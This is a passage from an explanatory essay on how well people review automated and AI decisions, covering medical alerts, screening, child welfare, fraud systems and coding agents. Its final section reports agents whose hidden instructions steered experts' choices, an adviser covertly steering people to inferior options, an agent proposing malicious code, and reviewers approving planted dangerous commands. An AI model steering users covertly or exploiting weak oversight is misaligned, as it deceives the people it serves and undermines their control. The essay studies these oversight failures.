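Those figures suggest that the physicians trusted the AI too little at the start and too much at the end. They would have scored about 90% by always following the AI when it was 90% reliable, so they must have rejected some good advice. When it was always wrong, they still got about four cases in ten wrong, although they might have missed some of those without advice.

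Training in AI does not seem to be enough to keep reviewers from being misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which AI-trained physicians diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received only sound advice scored about 85%, and those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73%.

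Explanations have not helped much either. In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, predictions from a deliberately biased AI cut clinicians' accuracy from 73% to 61.7%. When clinicians also saw explanations that could have revealed the bias, their accuracy was 63.9%, an improvement that could be due to chance.

### Making it easier to disagree

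People may accept a wrong answer because rejecting it takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's readings of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Requiring some of them to correct any reading they marked as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong readings. People sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those enthusiastic about it.

Many alert systems also require a written reason or a supervisor's approval before an override. These rules may discourage careless overrides, but they could also discourage justified ones. An organisation could reduce this risk by letting reviewers flag a problem with one click and give the details later.

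Another simple remedy is to warn reviewers about AI errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment in which 93% of participants who had received a warning later said that they had noticed mistakes by the AI, compared with 81.6% of the others. Among those who noticed mistakes, warned and unwarned participants gave similar estimates of how common the mistakes were. It is also easier to know that an AI makes mistakes than to recognise one in a particular case.

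Some researchers recommend that reviewers form their own view before they see the system's. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became more likely to defer to it. Yet forming a view first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial. It may help only when reviewers are fairly confident in their view, and a doctor who is unsure what a heart sound means has little reason to stand by an initial guess.

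### The same mark from a colleague or a machine

Advice from an AI usually differs from a colleague's in content as well as source, so it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to the content or the source. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated the two by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and randomly telling each teacher that the mark came from a colleague or from an algorithm. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw one that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. Teachers could easily work out the right mark from a list showing which of the five answers were correct.

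When the mark was too harsh and labelled as a colleague's, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the correct one. When it was labelled as an algorithm's, the gap was about 0.3 points (22%) larger, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference to the gap, which was 1.9 points with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the algorithm's.

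The label affected teachers' marking, but the mark they were shown seems to have affected it more. Even when teachers had the correct answers in front of them and thought a colleague had made the mistake, their own marks were still far from accurate. An organisation that worries only about deference to AI could overlook the more general tendency of reviewers to stay close to any figure they have been shown.

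Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw a harsh algorithm as competent. The teachers' ratings fit this poorly, since they rated the algorithm's ability below a colleague's in both situations, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. People seem able to defer to a system they say they don't rate highly, so a survey of staff attitudes may be a poor guide to whether staff will catch the system's errors.

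The direction of the error also mattered in the Maryland sentencing study, but judges resisted harsh mistakes more than lenient ones. The pattern may depend on what each profession considers a careful decision. The teachers also had little at stake, as each marked one invented exercise for a 50-cent donation to charity.

### Do reviewers lose the skill to check?

A person willing to overrule a system must also be able to do the task without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

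The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and a fall of six percentage points would matter to patients. But something other than lost skill might explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres' workload had nearly doubled. The number of examinations, including those with the AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

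The results with the AI also raise doubts. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in about 25% of examinations, still below the rate without it in the first period. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or something else had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, and searched less actively on days without it. A change of habit would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to spend the same period following similar doctors who never used the AI.

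Skill loss could be a greater danger with rare events, because reviewers have few chances to practise on real ones. If a system also handles all the easier cases, reviewers may lose the practice that teaches them what a normal case looks like.

### How one person can trust a system too much and too little

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (taking no precautions while it is silent). In the million-case example, more than 99% of the alerts are false, but almost none of the silences are wrong. A reviewer who learns from experience will come to distrust the alerts and trust the silences, and will nearly always be right. The same nurse could then dismiss a true alert and later reassure a worried family because the system hasn't raised an alert.

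The same habit can also produce both too much trust and too little. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave an AI's predictions too little weight, whereas the physicians in the heart-sound trial gave a failing AI too much. Suppose a reviewer sides with the system in 70% of disagreements, regardless of the case. The reviewer will often reject good advice if the system is right in 90% of those disagreements, and will usually accept bad advice if it is right in only 10%. Telling this reviewer to trust the system more, or less, would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

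Many remedies that reduce one kind of error can increase another. Warning people that the system makes mistakes may help them stop a false alert, but it also gives them a reason to dismiss a true one. Removing false alerts should make the real ones easier to recognise, but as the remaining alerts become more reliable, people have less reason to check them. In their commentary on medical AI, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that people's watchfulness is an unreliable safeguard and propose designing systems to support it.

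One way to do so is to give reviewers information that helps them tell good advice from bad, instead of a general instruction about trust. Prescribers who overrode kidney alerts as often as allergy alerts might have behaved differently if the software had displayed a note that overriding kidney alerts was usually a mistake and overriding allergy alerts was usually right.

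## Where has human review of alerts improved results in practice?

A helpful on-screen note can improve reviewers' decisions, and so can letting them gather evidence that the system does not have. A nurse can examine the patient behind an alert, and a social worker can consider what a worried teacher has just reported. Several field studies have found better results in settings like these. Most of them tested the alert, the review and the treatment that followed together, so it is often unclear how much the reviewers contributed.

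### Nurses between the alert and the ward

Kaiser Permanente, which owns 21 hospitals in Northern California, uses a program that calculates every hour how likely each adult on a general ward is to die there or need an unplanned move to intensive care in the next 12 hours. It raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%.

The alert goes to a specially trained nurse working remotely, and ward staff do not see it. The remote nurse reads the patient's record and decides whether to contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), an account by AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and has three hours to act on the alert and consult a doctor. The doctor can start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange palliative care.

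Kaiser introduced the program at 19 of the hospitals one after another between 2016 and 2019. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared patients who triggered an alert at a hospital that already had the program with patients who would have triggered one at a hospital that did not have it yet. In the first group, 15.8% died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjustment for severity of illness, hospital, trends over time and other factors, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% CI 10% to 22%).

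The staggered start matters because hospital care often improves anyway. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a review of a simpler and widely used score, found signs of lower mortality only in studies that compared a hospital with its own past, and no evidence of improvement in studies with a separate comparison group.

Mortality hardly changed among Kaiser patients who never triggered an alert, which is some evidence against a general improvement in care. But these patients' admissions to intensive care fell by about 6%, so something besides the response to alerts may have been changing. Escobar and colleagues could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture, and they found no clear differences in treatment or monitoring that would explain the lower mortality among patients who did trigger alerts.

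The study also cannot isolate the effect of the review step. The comparison patients had neither alerts nor remote nurses, and the program added staff training, palliative care procedures and round-the-clock rapid-response nurses who had no other patients. To measure what the remote nurses add, Kaiser would have to send some alerts straight to the rapid-response nurses and compare the results.

There is some reason to think the remote nurses help. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues of another automated score, which did not reduce deaths or intensive-care admissions. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and ward nurses largely ignored the score. Kaiser wanted to protect its ward staff from this kind of alarm fatigue. Its program handles about 16,000 alerts a year (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*), or only about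 two per hospital per day. If each record took 15 minutes to read, the remote nurses would need about 11 hours a day to cover all 21 hospitals. However, Kaiser's score may also have been better than the one Bedoya and colleagues studied.

Kaiser's threshold keeps the number of alerts low, but it also means the program detects only 49% of deteriorations. The remote nurses cannot help patients who never trigger an alert.

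The remote nurse mostly reads the same record as the program, so the most useful new evidence probably comes from the nurse at the bedside. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* offers some evidence that nurses know things the usual data leave out. It compares models that predict cardiac arrest or death 12 hours ahead, using a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, with a maximum of 1. A model based on clinical data such as vital signs scored 0.16. Adding patterns in nurses' record-keeping that reflect concern about a patient raised the score to 0.25.

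A smaller study, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo et al., 2024), covered 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where a high score led a nurse and a doctor to work through the case together. It compared patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups are almost equally sick, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. The researchers estimated that the alert and the response to it cut the risk of a bad outcome by 10.4 percentage points. A bad outcome meant a call to the rapid-response team, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

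Hakimzada, a hospital doctor who assessed the study for *The Hospitalist*, notes that it found no fall in deaths and that it tested the whole sequence of steps. Two of the three outcomes are also decisions by staff. A nurse has less need to call the rapid-response team if a doctor is already treating the patient because of the alert, so calls could fall even if patients were no healthier.

### Two sepsis alerts with very different records

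In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save lives. Two sepsis warning systems have had very different results.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, a sepsis alert system, with nurses and intensive-care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that over two years at five hospitals, the system raised 31,591 alerts, about nine per hospital per day, and detected 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of all alerts, and did so within three hours for 73% of all alerts. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

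Adams and colleagues then found that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. This comparison is better evidence about the human response than the Kaiser study because every patient in it had an alert.

But nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. A doctor may confirm an obvious case at once and hesitate over a confusing one, and patients with confusing symptoms may be more likely to die for other reasons. An overstretched ward might also respond late and give worse care in general. Statistical adjustment can reduce these problems but may not remove them, so part of the 3.3 points could have causes other than response speed.

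The second system comes from Epic, which sells electronic record software to hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the system's first version detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

Epic's model also seems to have flagged patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. It fell to 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Such an order is a sign that a clinician is already worried, and a model that picks up such signs will often flag the right patient too late to be useful.

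Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, while the figure for TREWS was 89%. TREWS gave better alerts, which could explain part of the gap, and the two systems also differed in their training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support. The figures therefore don't show that the Johns Hopkins clinicians who used TREWS were more diligent. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives much of the credit to the clinicians who helped design TREWS. This is plausible, but no study has tested it by varying only clinicians' involvement in the design.

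The second version of Epic's sepsis model ranks patients better than the first, but most of its alerts are still false. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, the model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but it had a low positive predictive value and produced many alerts.

The apparent alert load depends on how researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a positive predictive value of 14.5% when each hospital stay counts once. But the model repeatedly updates its prediction, and when every prediction counts separately, the value is about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Staff who received a new alert each time the score was high would see a rate closer to 4%, which is another reason to suppress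 repeat alerts.

Other research suggests sepsis alerts can help. In a randomised trial in Thailand, described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (95% CI 9% to 29%). None of this shows whether patients would do better or worse if treatment started automatically, without a clinician's judgment.

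### Deciding which mammograms need a second reader

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored the mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also had the AI's advice as they read.

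The first results, from 80,033 women, were mainly a safety check. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a borderline difference that could have been due to chance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later results, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, and had 44% less reading to do with AI support.

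Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Researchers therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These include many of the cancers that screening missed, and they often grow quickly. In the latest results, the group with AI support had 12% fewer interval cancers. This was enough to establish that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, which was the trial's aim, but the reduction itself could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

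The AI may have helped partly by making cancer more common among the images that two people read. If the 44% cut in readings came from replacing most double readings with single ones, about 12% of women still had two readers. In a Norwegian study of the same version of the software, 87% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10. If that also held in Sweden, roughly one in 22 of the mammograms with two readers contained a cancer that screening found, compared with one in 156 overall. Radiologists tend to miss fewer cancers when cancers are more common, so these images should be easier to read well.

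By the same arithmetic, only about one in 1,070 of the remaining women's mammograms, which had a single reader, would contain a cancer that screening found. A radiologist reading them might therefore become less attentive or too quick to dismiss a suspicious area. In the Norwegian study, more than half of the women with interval cancers had mammograms that scored below 10, so they would have had only one reader under the MASAI procedure. The trial's interval-cancer results are reassuring about the combined effect, but they do not separate the two groups of mammograms.

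The MASAI trial provides strong evidence that most women do not need a second radiologist to read their mammograms once the AI is in use. It can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because a radiologist read every mammogram. It also can't separate the benefit of using the AI to choose which mammograms get two readers from the benefit of giving radiologists the AI's advice.

The ScreenTrustCAD study instead used AI as a third reader. Lehnen and colleagues describe how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers did better than the usual two. This arrangement saves less of the radiologists' time, but it keeps their first opinions independent of the AI and gives them a chance to catch cancers they would otherwise have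 missed.

### A risk score that left out the allegation

In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose the families for which these teams could see a risk score. Their trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with child-protection services. It did not include the current allegation, which the team had heard read aloud just before looking at the score. The team therefore had important evidence that the algorithm lacked, as did the hotline workers in Allegheny County who partly made up for a faulty tool.

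The researchers measured harm with an index of six types of hospital visit that can be signs of abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations, a barely statistically significant effect (95% interval from almost zero to about 0.10). Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower, but this difference alone could be due to chance.

Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Teams investigated about the same number of children either way, so they seem to have chosen better with the score. The children they decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards when the score was available, though this difference was less certain.

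Surprisingly, teams did not become more likely to investigate children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the current allegation. Notes from the discussions offer some support, since teams with access to the score more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new. The benefit was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

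The workers had an easier task than the radiologists who counted the same X-ray evidence twice. The workers knew that the score summarised a family's history and that the allegation was separate evidence to weigh against it. The county had deliberately limited the information the algorithm used. Adding the allegation might have made the score more accurate but harder for workers to combine with their own judgment.

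The score may also have made decisions fairer. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores, but with it the rates were about the same. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

There are also good reasons to be cautious about the main result. The researchers chose the six types of hospital visit in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no measurable effect on new abuse reports or foster care placements, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on placements. It would be worth repeating the trial elsewhere before assuming other counties would get the same benefit.

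The trial is good evidence of augmentation, because it isolates the effect of giving teams the score. It is only suggestive evidence of synergy, because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, generously to the algorithm, that children it would have passed over would have done no worse without an investigation. The teams with the score still did slightly better than the simulated policy, but the difference could be due to chance.

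Outcomes for children with the highest possible score help show whether workers should have followed the score more closely. Among these children, those whom teams did not investigate went on to have almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average when teams could not see the score, but only about 0.1 more when they could. Requiring teams to investigate every child with the top score would therefore have helped much less once workers could see the score.

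### Fraud findings with and without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rare comparison between automatic decisions and decisions with some human involvement. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS to flag possible benefit fraud. Some findings took effect automatically, while others were referred to staff. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that people wrongly accused of fraud lost wages, tax refunds and in some cases their homes. In 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

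The agency later reviewed the findings that people had not appealed. The results appear in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure often cited in accounts of the scandal comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

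The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators prevented many mistakes, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random, and the referred cases may have had stronger evidence of fraud. Staff also had contact with the claimants in these cases, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). That contact could prevent mistakes, but claimants whom staff could reach may have differed from those who never answered a letter. Appeals could also distort the comparison. If wrongly accused people were more likely to appeal after dealing with an investigator, fewer of the investigators' mistakes would be left for the review to find.

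The table also covers only people whom the agency penalised, so it cannot show how much real fraud the investigators dismissed.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. The agency's error was still serious, because it had accused them of dishonesty and penalized them for it.

Even with an investigator involved, the agency reversed almost half of the findings, and one faulty rule explains much of this. The rule averaged a person's wages for a quarter over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first eight weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have hidden earnings of $500 a week while out of work. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

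By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the findings that involved staff and reversed 6,872. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of these reversals, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Only about 13% of the reviewed findings were reversed for other reasons. The errors from averaged wages were correlated, because an investigator who applied the agency's averaging rule would confirm the computer's mistake however carefully they worked.

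Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency contacted claimants and learned something new. Investigators might have avoided some of these errors by asking the same questions earlier. In August 2015 the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings and left them to trained staff, who contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. This change would not have been enough if staff had kept averaging wages.

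### What made review useful

The more successful programmes gave reviewers access to new evidence, time to gather it, a manageable number of alerts and a useful way to respond. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so how much each one matters is unknown. In these cases, they do seem to depend on one another.

Successful review seems to depend most on new evidence. Michigan's investigators could take action and had more time than a missile-warning officer, but many of them were applying the computer's rule to the same wage records. The time reviewers need depends on how hard the evidence is to get. In Colorado, most discussions took less than 15 minutes, which was apparently enough because the team already had the allegation and could look up the family's records.

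The number of alerts affects whether reviewers can gather information the model doesn't have. Kaiser's rapid-response nurses can visit a patient when there are about two alerts a day. With 24 false alerts for each true one, even a conscientious nurse would have to dismiss many from the screen, using only the data the model had. An organisation that can't reduce the number of alerts might do better to have reviewers examine a few patients properly than glance at every record.

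Mistakes also do less harm when the action that follows an alert is useful in itself. If Kaiser's alert is wrong about the next 12 hours, the patient gets an extra assessment, which they will often need anyway, since about one in six patients who triggered an alert died within 30 days. A wrong fraud finding in Michigan could make an honest person lose their wages or home. Kaiser's nurses can therefore forward an alert when they are unsure, whereas Michigan's investigators needed much stronger evidence to confirm fraud.

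## Can people check the work of AI agents?

Kaiser's rapid-response nurses answer one question about one patient, and they can look for evidence at the bedside. It is harder to supervise an *AI agent*, a system that carries out many steps by itself to complete a task. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a website bug, the agent may read files, make a plan, edit code, run dozens of commands and report what it did. The programmer might review individual commands, the plan or the finished code.

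The agent also supplies most of what the reviewer sees. It selects the options to present, and its summary may leave out a step that went wrong, so a reviewer who relies on the summary has no independent evidence of what the agent did. The agent may also have more knowledge of the task than the reviewer, and when an AI is better at a task than a person, the two together tend to do worse than the AI alone.

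Most of an agent's actions are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents running on the company's models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because an AI model classified the actions. But an event that is rare among actions can be fairly common among sessions. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful and an agent takes 200 actions per session, about 18% of sessions will include at least one harmful action.

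### How often do people approve an agent's requests?

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. In its own survey of software practitioners, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully.

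A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't approve everything out of habit.

Plans may be easier to judge than commands because a plan describes what the agent intends to do, while a command may reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but allows the agent to run whatever code the file contains.

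Planting dangerous requests is a better test of whether people notice them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89%. These are the results for each combination, partly calculated from the published counts:

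| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed. They refused fewer probably because some of the commands that the check missed also looked harmless to them.

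Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the effect that long runs of harmless cases have on radiologists and baggage screeners, though people who received more requests may also have worked differently from the start.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the automated check the default. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at their jobs. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for the check, so the comparison covers only false negatives. The company still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They might do better than the testers did, especially if they see only a few important requests.

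Knowing about the danger does not seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 62% of developers were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. But developers who had heard of incidents involving agents had almost three times the odds of often approving actions without close review, after adjustment for how much they used agents. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

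Some experienced users may be changing how they supervise agents rather than giving up on supervision. In Anthropic's usage data, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it 750 times do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they are replacing a gate with a switch. This could be sensible if they notice serious mistakes in time, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether they do.

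People who review finished code approve far less of it, but they too become more lenient. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' contributions to open-source software. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and they wrote fewer comments. Meanwhile, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust. However, reviewers would also have less to comment on if the agents' code was improving, and the study did not measure the code's quality.

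Reviewers do sometimes stop a harmful change. In 2026, an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing proposed malicious code to a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it, according to the institute's statement in Out-Law News.

### Experts who followed a coin flip

Supervising an agent involves more than recognising dangerous commands, because agents also help with decisions that have more than one defensible answer. People usually assume that the expert in charge still makes those decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026.

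Fifty professionals trained in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. The professionals had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend expanding or ending it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions they had to make about the analysis. They chose between two measures of productivity (crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs) and between two standard methods of comparing farms. They also decided whether their estimate should cover all member farms or only those that used the service, and whether to give larger farms more weight.

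For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, the researchers used a coin flip to choose which option the agent would favour. They gave the agent hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's favoured option in 86% of the four analytical decisions, when chance alone would give 50%. The researchers had registered four effects to measure. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent's preference had no effect:

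| Effect of the agent's preference on the chance of... | Percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| choosing an option in the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| making a particular final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| making a recommendation that conflicted with the analyst's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| abandoning a position the analyst had already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

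The first row restates the 86% figure. Analysts chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and could be due to chance. But the agent's preferences in the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% figure. Still, it suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion through the choice of methods, even if the expert makes the final decision.

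The analysts' own accounts revealed little of this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This doesn't mean the analysts were hiding anything, since people may reasonably adopt arguments that convince them. But an organisation that reads such a justification could easily mistake it for an independent judgment.

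Timing probably contributed. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

### Deference is not the same as error

The trial's main limitation is that none of the options was wrong, so it measures how often experts defer to an agent but not how often they would accept a mistake. An analyst with no strong preference between two good methods loses little by accepting a suggestion.

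The agent may even have improved the work overall. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it. But all 50 analysts in the trial had the agent, so this was not part of the randomised comparison, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The trial used a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started. They told the agent to take a side, which a normal user would not do. But an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so an agent can strongly favor certain options without being told to. If many teams use the same agent, their analyses could agree without being independent.

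In another experiment, Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave an AI adviser a hidden aim of steering people towards inferior options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), this raised the odds of preferring an inferior option about five- to eightfold, and most participants still called the adviser helpful. Participants were making personal choices with a chatbot, so an expert checking an agent's analysis might do better.

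Expertise seems to help with some kinds of error. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science test that a large US company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often accepted slower progress to break the task into parts and check the agent's work. Expertise may protect people better against invalid work than against a defensible suggestion, because the latter contains no mistake to find.

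### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the current design of agents makes people less able to oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging the safety of each step, and the agent produces text and actions faster than they can read. Long sessions tire users and lead them to approve requests without much thought. Over months, they may also lose the skills needed to recognise a mistake, because the agent now does the work that kept those skills in practice.

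The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, specific to systems trained on people's reactions. If tired users approve confidently worded plans that are quick to read, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training may produce agents whose plans are easier to approve but harder to check. The argument is plausible, but they describe this as a potential feedback loop and do not measure it.

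Their remedies are for developers and employers. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's, or ask them at important moments what assumption an approval depends on. They could also request approval only for decisions that need human judgment, and group related actions so users can review them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the task without AI. They could also choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work, and drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

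In the Anthropic trial, analysts who had already taken a position switched to the agent's side 60% of the time when it disagreed with them. The overall rate was 86%, so forming a view first may help, but most of these analysts still gave theirs up. The comparison is imperfect because analysts who took an early position may have differed from the rest. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the agent would give the best argument for each option.

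Extra steps can also backfire if they make disagreement harder than approval, as in the experiment with greenhouse gas readings.

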